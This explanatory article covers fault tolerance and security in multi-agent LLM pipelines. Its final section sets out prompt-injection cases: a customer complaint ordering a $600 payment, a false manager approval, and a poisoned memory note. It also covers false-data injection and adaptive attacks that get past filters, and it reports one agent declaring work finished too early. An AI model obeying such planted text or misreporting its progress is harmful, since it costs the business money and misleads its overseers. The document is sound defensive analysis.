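| Chance that an exposed agent adopts the claim (q) | New adopters per wrong agent at 16 links | Links per agent that meet both goals |
|---|---|---|
| 1/6 | 0.32 | 16 to 31 |
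| 1/3 | 0.64 | 16 to 24 |
| 2/3 | 1.28 | None |

If q is above about 0.52, no arrangement is both accurate enough and able to keep errors from spreading. The developer then has to make agents less likely to accept false claims from other agents or make each agent more accurate.

The boundary between a claim dying out and spreading isn't sharp in a small group. Niu and colleagues ran 21,000 simulations and counted an outbreak when at least seven of the 32 agents adopted the claim. With q = 1/3, outbreaks occurred in 4.6% of runs at 16 links, where the claim should die out, and in 19.6% at 30 links, where it should spread.

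The example's accuracy estimate is optimistic because it treats errors as independent. If errors are as correlated as those in Kohli's panel, any number of neighbours is worth at most about 2.6 independent votes. A majority vote among three independent voters who are each right 65% of the time is right only 72% of the time. Real agents might therefore gain little accuracy from the extra links while still facing the added contagion.

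### A fixed communication budget

So far, every new link adds exposure. Suppose instead that each agent has a fixed amount of communication, b, and divides it among its neighbours. With k links, each neighbour receives b/k, so

new adopters per wrong agent = q × k × (b/k) = qb

The number of links each agent has does not affect how fast a wrong claim spreads at first. An agent with 30 neighbours reaches more of them than an agent with eight, but has proportionally less influence on each. Niu and colleagues prove this for any arrangement where every agent has someone to send to and all agents are equally susceptible. The links can still affect how far the claim eventually spreads. In simulations with q = 2/3 and the same budget, outbreaks occurred in 15.8% to 28.2% of runs, depending on the number of links.

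The right assumption depends on how the pipeline delivers messages. Pasting the order report into ten prompts doesn't make it a tenth as convincing in each, so exposure per link probably describes most pipelines better. A budget is more realistic when a subagent can send only a few messages per run.

### Six agents with one false claim

Niu and colleagues also tested the effect of links between agents by running six copies of grok-4.3 on 36 invented tasks, each with two possible answers. Every agent had a private source with a stated reliability between 0.74 and 0.90. They planted a false answer in one agent, and its neighbours saw that answer with a stated reliability of 0.80.

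| Links per agent | Neighbours who adopted the false answer at once (36 tasks) | Share of the other five agents who ever adopted it (12 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 (ring) | 0.67 | 20% |
| 4 | 1.33 | 33% |
| 5 (fully connected) | 1.67 | 33% |

A third of the exposed neighbours adopted the answer in every arrangement, so the extra links did harm only by exposing more agents. The design largely guaranteed this result. In all 420 decisions, the model chose the answer from the source with the higher stated reliability, so only the two agents with private sources rated 0.74 and 0.78 could be misled. Four links were enough to reach them, so a fifth did not change the final spread.

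The experiment confirms that an error reaches more agents when there are more links. It can't show how readily agents believe a natural mistake, because real messages don't come with a reliability score. The shop could estimate this for its own pipeline by inserting wrong prices into test cases and counting how many agents repeat them at each handoff.

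## Which arrangements of agents hold up under faults

Links between agents spread false claims, but they can also keep a pipeline working when an agent crashes or a message is lost. How much work survives depends largely on whether another agent has the missing information or can fetch it again.

### Six ways to arrange the refund pipeline

The table shows six ways to build the refund pipeline and what one faulty agent does to each, before the verifier checks the payment.

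| Arrangement | In the refund pipeline | An agent crashes | An agent misreports the price paid as $75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | One agent reads the order, the message and the policy, and decides. | The case stops until the harness restarts it. | No other agent reads the order, so none can object. |
| Independent workers | Three agents each decide the whole case without contact, and a program collects their decisions. | The other two still deliver. | The program receives $75, $60 and $60, and can take the majority if it compares them. |
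| Chain | The order agent reports to the message agent, which reports to the policy agent. | Every later agent waits for input that never comes. | Every later agent works with $75. |
| Orchestrator with subagents | The orchestrator requests each report and passes it on. | The orchestrator can replace a crashed subagent. If the orchestrator itself crashes, all work stops. | The orchestrator passes on $75 unless it checks the report. |
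| Peers | All agents read one another's messages and divide the work among themselves. | Another agent can take over if it notices the gap. | The others may correct the figure or adopt it. |
| Hybrid | An orchestrator directs the work, and the order subagent also reports directly to the policy subagent. | If the orchestrator crashes after the order report goes out, the policy subagent still has the price. | Both copies contain $75, so they seem to confirm each other. |

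Researchers name these arrangements inconsistently. "Flat" can mean a group of peers or a chain with one extra link, and "hierarchical" can mean a supervisor with a single worker or a judge that compares several answers. Some results that seem to conflict come from different designs with the same name.

### A second path for the evidence

*When Messages Go Wrong* (October 2026) reports more than 29,000 tests of workflows built with AutoGen, an open-source agent framework. The 100 tasks covered online shopping, website administration, a discussion forum, software repair and office work. The models were DeepSeek V4 Flash, Qwen3.8-27B and Qwen3.5-9B. A program between the agents dropped, delayed or altered their messages but did not change the models or tools.

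The researchers compared three workflows:

- **Sequential:** a planner instructs a worker, the worker sends its evidence to a verifier, and the verifier reports to an agent that makes the final decision.
- **Hierarchical:** a supervisor gives the task to a worker, receives the evidence, checks it and decides.
- **Flat:** the chain is the same as in Sequential, but the worker also sends a copy of its evidence directly to the deciding agent.

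Despite its name, Flat is not a group of equals. It is a chain with a second path for one message.

Under faults, Flat completed 53.0% of tasks, Sequential 3.3% and Hierarchical 3.2%. The choice of faults explains much of this gap. In the main experiment, five of the six kinds of fault hit the message that carried the worker's evidence, and only Flat had a second, untouched copy of that message. The 53.0% therefore measures how well a spare copy works when faults mostly hit the original. A spare copy could help much less in a pipeline with a different mix of faults.

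A simple formula shows the limit. Let s be the chance that everything works up to the point where the paths divide, and h the chance that one copy of the evidence then arrives intact. If the two copies fail independently,

success with one path = s × h

success with two paths = s × [1 − (1 − h)²]

If s and h are both 90%, the second path raises success from 81% to 89%. Adding more paths could not raise it above 90%, because they all depend on the same earlier work, which succeeds only 90% of the time.

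The experiment showed the same limit. Flat's success rate was about 66.5 percentage points higher than that of the other workflows when the evidence message was lost, and about 42 points higher when its content was wrong. The difference was at most 0.7 points when the fault affected the request to the worker or the result of a tool call, both of which come before the paths divide. In the refund pipeline, sending the order report to the policy subagent by two routes protects against losing the report, but it does not help if the order subagent never receives the customer number.

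Some workflows can recover from the loss of an early message by repeating the work. The next table shows how often DeepSeek V4 Flash completed website administration tasks after one kind of message went missing. It includes only tasks that the same workflow completed when there was no fault.

| Workflow | Request to the worker lost | Tool result lost | Evidence lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential | 90.7% | 72.2% | 0% |
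| Hierarchical | 94.6% | 62.5% | 0% |
| Flat | 87.0% | 75.9% | 94.4% |

In these tasks the worker reads one page after another, so it often gets another chance to see what it missed. The researchers examined 110 Sequential and Hierarchical runs that had lost a tool result. In 82 of them the worker later received another table of data, and 74 of those runs succeeded. All 28 runs without a later table failed. The evidence message comes after the worker has finished reading, so Sequential and Hierarchical had no such chance. The forum, software and office tasks didn't offer one either, and every comparable run failed after losing a request or tool result.

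### Damaged messages and silent failures

A damaged message could do more harm than a missing one. When the evidence message disappeared, the Flat arrangement succeeded in 78.9% to 100% of comparable software repair runs, depending on the model. When the message arrived with required fields missing, Flat always failed, even though the deciding agent also received a complete copy. If both copies arrive, the agent therefore needs to be able to tell which one to use.

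Some of these failures may be due to the grading, because a run could fail for lack of proper evidence even if its answer was right. One forum task failed even though its answer matched the expected one, because the verifier had accepted a message without three required fields. Requiring evidence is sensible for a refund, where the shop needs to know why it paid, but it makes the failure rates higher than a count of wrong answers would.

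The most harmful fault also depended on the task. With Flat, altered evidence caused 99.6% of shopping runs to fail but only 3.1% of software repair runs. A developer can't apply a failure rate from one kind of work to another.

Of the 8,335 failures with complete detection records, 20.7% were silent. The share was 76.2% when message content was missing and 26.3% when it was altered. None were silent when the evidence message disappeared or missed its deadline, because the workflow could detect that the message had not arrived.

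Most of the failures that the second path eliminated were visible ones. In the runs with complete records, Sequential failed 94.6% of the time and Flat 32.1%. Silent failures barely changed, falling from 17.6% of runs to 16.6%, and made up more than half of Flat's failures. Counting only visible failures would therefore overstate the improvement, since they fell about fivefold while total failures fell about threefold.

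Changing the workflow helped far more than changing the model. On 1,408 test cases that all the configurations shared, switching to Flat rescued 19.3% to 27.0% of failed runs, while switching models rescued 0.2% to 4.5%. The two changes rescued mostly different runs, so a developer could benefit from both. The study did not include the strongest models available in 2026, which might be better at noticing a gap and asking for the missing information, though they still could not use a report that never arrived.

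### Sending a message again or reading the source again

The researchers tested two kinds of protection in another 1,098 runs. One resent lost messages and discarded duplicates. The other checked the evidence and fetched it again if it was incomplete or inconsistent. Of 106 runs that failed without protection, the first kind rescued 72 and the second rescued the other 34, so both were needed to rescue them all.

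Fetching the evidence again works only if the new copy is free of the original fault. The next table shows how many of 18 runs succeeded with no protection and with both kinds of protection combined.

| What the fault affected | Sequential: without protection | Sequential: with protection | Flat: without protection | Flat: with protection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The first evidence message | 0 | 18 | 18 | 18 |
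| That message and every attempt to replace it | 0 | 0 | 18 | 18 |
| Every path for the evidence | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the refund pipeline, rereading the order after a misread price therefore helps only if the order database is correct and the connection to it works.

A run can succeed even when agents make errors within the workflow. In one part of the study, without protection, Flat completed every task, but in 97.2% of those runs an agent had accepted incorrect evidence. The second path kept the final answer correct. With protection, these errors disappeared.

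Fetching the evidence again only after a failed check, instead of every time, cut web requests in fault-free runs by 15.4% with the Sequential arrangement and 13.3% with the Flat one. Success rates stayed the same.

### What extra agents cost when nothing fails

Additional agents and links add overhead to every run, even when nothing breaks. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) measured this overhead without inserting any faults. The study compared five arrangements: a single agent, independent workers, an orchestrator with subagents, peers, and a hybrid. Its 260 configurations combined these arrangements with six sets of tasks and up to nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, the newest from 2025. Each arrangement had the same total reasoning budget, so each agent in a larger group had less.

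In relative terms, multi-agent teams ranged from 80.8% better than a single agent to 70.0% worse. The largest gain was in financial analysis, where using an orchestrator raised the success rate from 34.9% to 63.1%. One subagent could study the news while another read company filings and a third looked at operations. The largest loss was on PlanCraft, a set of Minecraft crafting tasks, where using independent workers lowered the success rate from 56.8% to 17.0%. Crafting an item requires a few steps in a fixed order. In one example, a single agent looked up the recipe, placed the materials and made the item. An orchestrator split the work among three agents, but it assigned one to research the recipe and another to check an inventory that everyone could already see, so only the third did necessary work.

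Averaged over all tasks and multi-agent arrangements, the change was −0.3%. The most reliable pattern was that extra agents stopped helping once a single agent could solve more than about 45% of the tasks. On the two task sets involving software and command-line work, this pattern held for 15 of 16 combinations of model and task set.

Kim and colleagues also report an "error amplification" of 17.2 for independent workers and 4.4 for an orchestrator with subagents. These numbers are not failure rates.

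| Arrangement | Mean success | Mean failure | Average turns | Error amplification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 46.6% | 53.4% | 7.2 | 1.0 |
| Independent workers | 37.0% | 63.0% | 11.4 | 17.2 |
| Peers | 47.7% | 52.3% | 26.1 | 7.8 |
| Orchestrator with subagents | 46.3% | 53.7% | 27.7 | 4.4 |
| Hybrid | 45.2% | 54.8% | 44.3 | 5.1 |

Independent workers failed 63.0% of tasks and a single agent failed 53.4%, so the workers failed 1.18 times as often. The 17.2 figure for independent workers is a trace-level estimate, based on the tokens in each run's record, of how much extra work coordination failures cause. It is not a ratio of task failure rates, because even a system that failed every task would fail only 1.87 times as often as the single agent.

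Error amplification also did not significantly predict success once Kim and colleagues accounted for other features of the arrangements (p = 0.658). A term combining it with the single agent's score was significant (p = 0.022), but not after correction for multiple tests. The analysis had little chance of isolating the effect of error amplification because it used one fixed value for each of the five arrangements. Any other difference between the arrangements, such as the number of messages, could explain the same differences in success.

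The program that collected the independent workers' answers joined them together without comparing them or choosing a majority, so their poor result is not evidence against voting. Doing the same in the refund pipeline would mean sending the payment subagent three conflicting decisions and leaving it to resolve them.

The hybrid's extra links came with more coordination failures, such as misread messages and conflicting assignments. On the study's measure, these were 12.4% for the hybrid, 3.2% for peers and 1.8% for the orchestrator with subagents. The hybrid also took six times as many turns as a single agent but did not succeed more often. A second path for one important report may be worthwhile, but linking every subagent to every other one adds new ways to fail.

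### When one agent makes mistakes

A hierarchy with only one path is at a disadvantage when messages are lost, but hierarchies did better in an experiment where the work contained mistakes. Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, made one agent faulty in each of six systems running on GPT-3.5 or GPT-4o. In some runs, they rewrote the agent's instructions so that it made hard-to-spot mistakes. In others, they replaced about a fifth of the lines or sentences in its messages with wrong ones. The tasks were programming, mathematics, translation and judging text quality.

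Average performance fell by 5.5% in the hierarchical systems, 10.5% in the flat ones, where agents talk to one another as equals, and 23.7% in the linear ones. The order was the same for both models and both ways of inserting mistakes. The paper's conclusion gives larger drops for hierarchy, of 12.1% and 9.2%, so the ranking is more trustworthy than the exact figures. Only two systems represented each arrangement, and the systems differed in their roles and prompts as well as in how their agents were linked.

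Huang and colleagues think hierarchies did well because an agent at the top saw several answers to the same question. In one system, two agents debate and a judge decides, so when one debater makes a mistake, the judge also sees an alternative. The supervisor in *When Messages Go Wrong* had only one worker and nothing to compare the worker's evidence with.

Adding checks made a chain almost as robust. One linear system, with an analyst, a programmer and a tester, scored 76.2 on programming tasks without faults and 43.3 when the programmer had faulty instructions. The score rose to 75.0 when Huang and colleagues told every agent to challenge the work it received and added an inspector that read and corrected all messages. In the tests by Jia and colleagues, Table-Critic owed much of its resilience to a similar loop of criticism and correction. Checking the work seems to have mattered more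 in these systems than how the agents were linked.

The checks can also miss errors. In an example from Huang and colleagues, an agent noticed a bug in a program but accepted the same code when a comment marked the bug as fixed. Such comments could mislead all six systems. Obvious errors sometimes helped, though. In one run, an inserted error led a second agent to ask for a correction, and the first agent then fixed both that error and an older, unmentioned one.

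A faulty agent that assigns work can lower performance more than a faulty agent that carries it out. In MetaGPT, the programming score was 22.0 with a faulty product manager and 26.8 with a faulty engineer. In Camel, it was 25.3 with a faulty instruction-giver and 29.3 with a faulty instruction-follower. The differences are small, but they have a plausible cause. If the orchestrator in the refund pipeline sends out the wrong order number, every subagent can do its job correctly and still work on the wrong refund.

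### Random errors and evenly spread links

Another kind of fault favours networks without a centre. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *ResMAS*, had groups of agents answer a question, read their neighbours' answers, revise their own and then take a majority vote. In each round, every agent had a probability p of giving a random answer. If F(p) is the group's accuracy at that error rate, its resilience is

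R = (1 / F(0)) × ∫₀¹ F(p) dp

A score of 0.8 means that the group keeps 80% of its fault-free accuracy, averaged over all error rates from 0 to 1.

On chess questions, resilience generally rose with the number of agents and links. In one comparison between networks with the same number of agents and the same number of links, a hierarchical network did better than one with a single central agent. Zhou and colleagues then trained a model to design resilient networks. For ten agents and ten links, it produced a network in which every agent had the same number of links.

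On mathematics problems, adding agents improved the optimised networks' resilience more than adding links did. With 10 agents, resilience was 0.813 with a limit of 10 links and 0.806 with a limit of 30. With 20 agents and 20 links, it was 0.849. Zhou and colleagues also tuned the prompts to warn agents about misleading answers from their neighbours, which contributed to the resilience.

Random answers are the easiest errors to outvote because they rarely agree with one another. An even network probably does well because no single random answer reaches most of the group at once. However, more links can help a persuasive false claim spread when many agents repeat it.

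### When a hub protects the pipeline

The findings on hierarchy are consistent once we account for the type of fault and what the hub (the central agent) does. A hub that only relays messages adds another point of failure. If the hub also compares reports or consults the source, it can stop an error, as the table shows for the refund pipeline.

| Fault | The hub only relays | The hub checks |
|---|---|---|
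| The order report goes missing. | The case stops, unless a second copy goes directly to the policy subagent. | The hub sees that the report is missing and has the order read again. |
| The order subagent reports $75. | The policy subagent receives $75. | The hub finds the mistake if it compares the report with the database or with a second, independent reading. |
| The hub sends out the wrong order number. | Every subagent works on the wrong order. | The result is the same if the hub compares the reports with its own wrong number. |

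The last row describes the weak point of every orchestrator. In Xie and colleagues' experiments, errors spread much further when they started with the supervisor than with a worker. An orchestrator outage also stops work that its subagents could otherwise finish. The refund pipeline needs a check outside the hub, such as a program that confirms that the order number matches the product in the customer's complaint.

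### Cognition's case for a single agent

Some mistakes arise only because several agents share a task. Walden Yan, co-founder of Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, published "Don't Build Multi-Agents" in 2025. jxnl.co's *Why Cognition does not use multi-agent systems* (2025), based on a session with Yan, compares dividing a task among agents to a game of telephone, in which important information gets lost. In its example, one agent draws the background for a copy of the mobile game Flappy Bird and another draws the bird, and their styles may not match because neither agent sees the other's decisions.

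According to the summary *Cognition / Devin*, Yan's remedy is to share the full record of an agent's work, not just individual messages. A single agent has that record automatically. In the refund pipeline, an agent that reads the complaint and the list of orders together is much more likely to notice that the customer is complaining about the kettle and not the toaster.

Agents may still fail when the right messages are delivered. *Getting Up to Speed on Multi-Agent Systems, Part 4* (Meiklejohn, 2026) describes Silo-Bench, a set of 1,620 experiments in which agents exchanged the information they needed but often failed to combine it into a correct answer.

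A single agent has no other agent to take over or challenge its output, so it depends on checkpoints and outside checks. It can also lose track of what it is doing on a large project. In April 2026, Cognition changed its position, announcing that "the landscape is different" and that Devin now used multiple agents in a few specific ways (Cognition, 2026).

One of those uses is review. According to ZenML's summary of Cognition's later article, a reviewing agent finds an average of two bugs in each proposed code change, and 58% of them are severe. These figures do not include bugs the reviewer misses. Review fits Yan's original argument fairly well, because the reviewer reads finished work and does not make competing decisions while another agent is writing. Cognition also uses manager agents for week-long tasks that involve several code changes, though training models to delegate and communicate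 well remains difficult.

### Cursor's planners and workers

Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, wanted to build projects too large for one agent, including a web browser. Lin's *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* reports that its researchers first tried giving all the agents equal status. Each agent claimed a task in a shared file, using a lock to keep others from changing the file at the same time. Some agents held locks for too long or never released them, and others failed while holding them. This slowed twenty agents to the speed of two or three. Without a leader, the agents also avoided difficult tasks and made small, safe changes.

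Cursor went through several designs before settling on the one in Lin's *Towards self-driving codebases*. Its main parts are:

1. A planner is responsible for the whole project and creates tasks but writes no code.
2. If part of the project is large enough, the planner hands it to a subplanner, which can do the same again.
3. A worker takes one task and works on its own copy of the code, without contacting other workers.
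4. When it finishes, the worker sends its planner a report with the result, any concerns and any departures from the plan.

This arrangement limits the damage from a crash because a failed worker holds no lock that the others need, and its planner can create the task again. An earlier version relied on one agent to plan, assign, review and merge everything, but that agent began to stop at random, do the workers' jobs itself and declare the project finished too early.

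Cursor also tried checking all changes at one point, an "integrator", but with hundreds of workers it became a bottleneck, and the researchers removed it. They also stopped requiring every change to be free of errors, because one typo could halt the system while many agents rushed to fix it. Errors then stayed at a low, steady rate, and Lin suggests a final round of repairs before release. This suits unreleased software, but not the refund pipeline, which can't send out wrong payments and repair them afterwards.

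Cursor's browser project had peaked at about 1,000 code changes per hour, and Cursor reports a peak of about 1,000 per second for the system it introduced in July 2026. The increase in speed revealed that the design still had a serious weakness. According to The Decoder's *Cursor's agent swarm suggests cheaper models can handle most coding*, two planners would sometimes build the same feature in different places without knowing about each other. Isolation had protected the agents from one another's crashes but had also hidden their decisions from one another, much as Yan had warned.

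Cursor responded by having agents record important decisions in shared documents. Code that depends on a decision refers to the document, and the compiler checks that the reference is valid. A neutral agent resolves conflicting changes. Cursor also tried giving reviewers different information. One saw a worker's full record, another saw only its output, and a third saw only the code. No reviewer caught everything, but they did better together.

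Cursor tested its new system against the old one by having each rebuild the database program SQLite from its manual. In the runs with the model Grok 4.5, the old system produced more than 70,000 conflicting changes within two hours, while the new one stayed below 1,000. After four hours, the new system passed 73% to 85% of the tests, depending on the models, and the old one passed 11% to 77%. Every version of the new system later reached 100%. In the runs The Decoder calls "solo", one model filled every role in a group of agents, so the test does not show what a single agent could have done with the same budget.

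The cheapest run used Claude Opus 4.8 as the planner and Cursor's own Composer 2.5 for the workers. It cost $1,339, compared with $10,565 when GPT-5.5 did everything. This seems to support spending on the planner and saving on the workers, though Composer 2.5's benchmark scores are close to those of GPT-5.5. The result is therefore compatible with Kim and colleagues' finding that, on web research, strong subagents under a weak orchestrator did better than weak subagents under a strong one.

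The refund pipeline resembles Cognition's problem more than Cursor's. A sound decision needs the complaint, the order and the policy, and all three fit easily into one context. One agent could therefore read them together and decide, while the verifier and the payment step stay separate. Splitting the reading among several agents would make more sense if each case involved hundreds of documents, or if the shop wanted to keep the agent that reads customers' messages from accessing the order database.

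## Limiting the damage from a compromised subagent

The false claims discussed so far were mostly accidents. An attacker who controls a subagent can choose what to claim and how and when to claim it, so a check that catches random errors may miss it.

An attacker usually compromises a subagent through something it reads. A customer's message or a web page may contain instructions that the model follows. A tool may return false results, or its description, which the model reads before using it, may lead the model to make the wrong call. A false note in memory shared by several agents can mislead all of them long after the attack. The survey *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety* (Jing, Hu et al., 2026) traces all of these problems to the system's failure to keep outside text separate from control.

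A compromised subagent's report can pass the problem on to the orchestrator, which never sees the suspicious text if it receives only a summary. *Don't Trust Your Upstream* (Liang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) showed that attackers can reach an agent with no outside contact through other agents it trusts by default. The paper's prototype defence blocked 94.8% of such attacks.

### A hostile message in the refund pipeline

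Suppose the customer who paid $60 for the kettle hides instructions for the software in the complaint, and the message subagent obeys them. The table shows what happens with and without three restrictions on that subagent.

| What the passage asks for | Without restrictions | With restrictions |
|---|---|---|
| Pay $600 to a new card | The message subagent shares the payment subagent's credentials and pays directly, so the verifier never sees the request. | The message subagent has no payment rights, and the payment service rejects the call. |
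| Report that a manager has approved $600 | The claim travels in a free-text report, and the policy subagent may believe it. | The report has three fields (product, problem and requested remedy), each filled from a short list. None can hold an amount or an approval. |
| Record that this customer's refunds need no checks | The note goes into shared memory, where agents read it in every later case. | The message subagent cannot write to shared memory, so the note is gone when the case closes. |

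The attacker can still make the subagent report an undamaged kettle as damaged. But the customer could do the same by lying, so taking over the subagent gains nothing. If the refund amount comes from the order database and the refund goes to the original card, the shop can lose at most $60 on the kettle.

The restrictions are easy to undo by accident. Adding a field called "notes" would let free text through again. A program has to reject any value that isn't on the list. The order number should come from the customer's account, because a number in the message could belong to somebody else's order. In the original pipeline, the orchestrator receives the complaint itself, so if the orchestrator is a language model, the same passage can compromise it too. An ordinary program should receive the complaint and give the orchestrator only a case number and the three fields.

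Least privilege means giving each agent only the permissions its job requires. NHIMG's *AI agent identity abuse exposes the limits of least privilege* suggests testing whether an agent needs a permission by removing it in a sandbox and checking whether the agent still completes its job.

### How CaMeL separates untrusted text from actions

The refund pipeline can have these restrictions built in because its steps never change. A general assistant needs different steps for every request. CaMeL, which Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues introduced in 2025, creates the separation anew each time:

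1. A privileged model reads the user's request, which CaMeL treats as trusted, and writes a short program of tool calls. It does not read the untrusted text that the tools return.
2. An interpreter runs the program. When a step has to find something in untrusted text, such as an amount in an email, a quarantined model reads the text and returns a value. The quarantined model cannot call tools.
3. The interpreter labels each value with its source and passes the label on to anything it computes from that value.
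4. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the labels against a policy that people wrote in advance. The policy might forbid a payment if the recipient's account number came from an email.

The labels matter as much as the two models. An attacker who can't add a payment to the program may still change the value that the quarantined model extracts. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested this with GPT-5.2 by planting false data that looked like trusted records. The attacks succeeded 49.1% of the time without a defence, 25.0% with the two models but no labels, and never in CaMeL's strict mode. In CaMeL's normal mode, 23.1% succeeded because a bug dropped some labels.

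Strict mode also tracks indirect influence. Suppose the program pays $60 only if the message reports damage. The amount comes from the order database, but the message determines whether the shop pays, so strict mode correctly treats the payment as influenced by the message. Every refund depends on what the customer says, so a policy that blocked all such payments would block all refunds. The shop would have to allow payments to the original card up to the price paid.

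### What CaMeL costs in completed tasks

Three evaluations in 2026 measured the effect on AgentDojo, a test suite in which agents do simulated office, banking, travel and chat tasks while some of the text they read contains attacks. Choi and colleagues planted false data. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) and *CapLite* (Xu, Liu and Nakayama, 2026) planted instructions. The figures for DeepSeek V4 Flash combine three sets of tasks.

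| Evaluation | Tasks completed without an attack: no defence | Tasks completed without an attack: CaMeL | Successful attacks: no defence | Successful attacks: CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choi and colleagues, GPT-5.2, strict mode (July) | 86.5% | 36.5% | 49.1% | 0% |
| Ma and colleagues, DeepSeek V4 Flash (June) | 89.5% | 38.6% | 22.6% | 0.8% |
| Xu and colleagues, average of 15 open-weight models (November) | 59.4% | 24.9% | 16.7% | 0.14% |

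In each case, CaMeL stopped nearly all the attacks but also prevented more than half of the useful work. Some of that work is lost because models can't write the program CaMeL requires. Xu and colleagues tested mostly small models, and with eight of the 15, more than 15% of each model's runs ended without a working program. Repeated repairs also raised average token use from 28,000 to 94,000 per run.

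CaMeL's effect also depends on the kind of task. Claude Haiku 4.5 completed 55.0% of the travel tasks with or without CaMeL, but its success rate on tasks in the chat service Slack fell from 95.2% to 23.8% with it. Many of the Slack tasks ask the agent to act on what it finds in messages or web pages, which is probably why plans written before reading them failed so often. Each set has only about 20 tasks, so these percentages are rough. A refund pipeline should lose less, because a developer can write its program once and test it.

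Xu and colleagues' CapLite gives the model less to decide. A planner that sees only the user's request fixes every action that will change something before any model reads outside text. Ordinary code then allows an action only if its recipient, amount and target appear in the request, and asks the user about any that don't. None of 13,935 attacks succeeded. When there was no attack, CapLite completed 28.1% of tasks, slightly more than CaMeL, and used 17,000 tokens per run.

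The shop could not adopt this rule unchanged, because CapLite trusts the person who makes the request, and in the refund pipeline that person may be the attacker. Taking the payee and amount from the request would let an attacker set the two values that need protection, so the pipeline must take them from the order database. CapLite also does not check the wording of messages, so if the agent that writes to the customer reads the complaint, the planted text could still shape the shop's reply.

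### Weaker defences and harder tests

Many lightweight defences seem effective until the attack changes. GPT-5.2 followed planted instructions in only 0.2% of the attacks by Choi and colleagues, even with no added defence, but attacks using false data succeeded about half the time. A filter for planted instructions flagged none of the 108 false-data attacks. A team that tests its pipeline only with planted instructions might therefore miss a vulnerability to false data.

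Ma and colleagues let a model revise each attack up to six times after seeing whether it worked. PIGuard, another filter, had stopped every fixed attack on GPT-4o-mini, but 28.0% of the revised ones got through. The rate was 54.2% when the user let the outside text decide what to do, as in "do everything on my to-do list", and 17.3% when the request specified everything. These results support designing a refund desk so that the message can select a remedy from a list but not define a new one.

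Another approach, Progent, has a model write the permissions for each task. When Xu and colleagues had each agent's own model do this, some attacks succeeded against 14 of the 15 models. Larger models did worse than smaller ones in the same family, with the attack success rate for Qwen3 rising from 3.0% on the smallest version to 14.2% on the largest. People or fixed code should therefore set the permissions.

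Restrictions reduce task completion more when tasks are open-ended. Progent lowered completion by at most 7 percentage points on AgentDojo, but on the AgentDyn tasks, which include shopping and software work, it cut GPT-4o-mini's completion rate from 46.7% to 6.7%. *AgentDyn* (2026) also found sharp drops for several other defences with GPT-4o. Agents that operate a screen are even harder to protect. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026), a fake cookie banner got past a defence in which two models checked the page.

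Asking a person to approve each action doesn't reliably close these gaps. In one demonstration by Choi and colleagues, three coding agents asked for approval before merging a harmful code change, but the reasoning they showed was based on the false data and made the change look safe. An employee who approves a refund should therefore see the order record itself rather than an agent's account of it.

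### Quarantine and revocation

When a restriction fails, the shop has to cut the subagent off. To quarantine a subagent is to hold back its messages and give it no new work. To revoke its credentials is to make the tools refuse them. A sensible order is:

1. The databases and the payment service stop accepting the subagent's credentials. Ending the subagent's process is not enough, because the attacker may have copied them.
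2. The harness holds back any undelivered reports and blocks writes to shared memory.
3. The shop lists the cases that the subagent has handled since the hostile message arrived and pauses any payments still due.
4. A new subagent with new credentials takes over from a clean saved state.

Cutting off one compromised subagent without stopping the others requires a separate identity for each. If they all share one key, revoking it stops every refund. NHIMG similarly notes that if an agent shares an employee's login, the company can't cut off the agent without disrupting the employee.

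Credentials that expire limit the loss even if nobody notices the attack. Suppose a stolen credential allows one $60 refund per minute. Over eight hours it could cost the shop $28,800. If it expired after five minutes and the attacker could not renew it, the loss would be $300.

The restrictions also help the shop decide when to quarantine a subagent. The message subagent never has a reason to call the payment service, so a single attempt is a strong warning sign. But an attacker could provoke such attempts to shut the refund desk down. The shop can avoid this by starting a fresh message subagent for every complaint and quarantining only the one that made the attempt. Jing and colleagues warn that recovery becomes much harder once agents share memory, which is another reason not to let the message subagent write to it.

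### Credibility scores

Instead of cutting an agent off, a pipeline can give its answers less weight. Ebrahimi, Dehghankar and Asudeh (2025), in *An Adversary-Resistant Multi-Agent LLM System via Credibility Scoring*, start every agent at a default score, such as 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, and update it after each task:

new score = old score × (1 + η × contribution × reward)

The reward runs from −1 for a bad team answer to 1 for a good one. The contribution is the agent's share in producing that answer, and a model judge usually estimates it. The parameter η sets how fast scores change. A coordinator then gives more weight to agents with higher scores.

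In teams of five with three adversaries, showing the coordinator the scores raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B on GSM8K from 65% to 75.5%. The scores also improved accuracy for most of the other small models and tasks, although a plain majority vote did better on GSM8K. The method depends heavily on its judge. When Ebrahimi and colleagues replaced GPT-4o mini with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model as the judge, Qwen's accuracy on GSM8K fell by 54%.

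The adversaries in these tests had instructions to introduce subtle errors. An attacker could instead behave well at first to raise its score. If η is 0.1 and five agents contribute equally to good answers, each contribution is 0.2 and each score rises by 2% per task, going from a newcomer's 0.5 to the maximum of 1 in about 35 tasks. If the attacker's agent then causes a bad answer entirely by itself, its score drops only to 0.9. It could do this six times and still score higher than a newcomer. If the judge mistakes the bad answer for a good one, the score doesn't fall at all.

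Credibility scores are better for finding agents that are often wrong than for deciding which agent may spend money. The refund limit should stay the same however good the policy subagent's record is.

### The Byzantine bound

Voting and scoring both raise the question of how many bad agents a group can survive. Leslie Lamport, Robert Shostak and Marshall Pease gave the classical answer in 1982. If f of n agents are Byzantine, the honest ones can be sure of agreeing on a value only if

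f < n/3

Four agents can therefore tolerate one liar, and seven can tolerate two.

Suppose one of three subagents is compromised. The order subagent tells the policy subagent that the price was $60, but the payment subagent tells the policy subagent that the order subagent said $75. Either the order subagent gave two different prices or the payment subagent is lying, and the policy subagent cannot tell which. A fourth subagent provides one more report to compare, so the honest subagents can settle on the majority.

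The bound covers the worst case, in which the liars know the procedure and work together. It also assumes that agents can't prove what others told them. If agents sign their messages and every message arrives within a known time, the honest ones can agree despite more liars. The bound only concerns whether honest agents agree, not whether they are correct, so if they all read the same wrong record, they will agree on $75.

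### Six "malicious" agents out of seven

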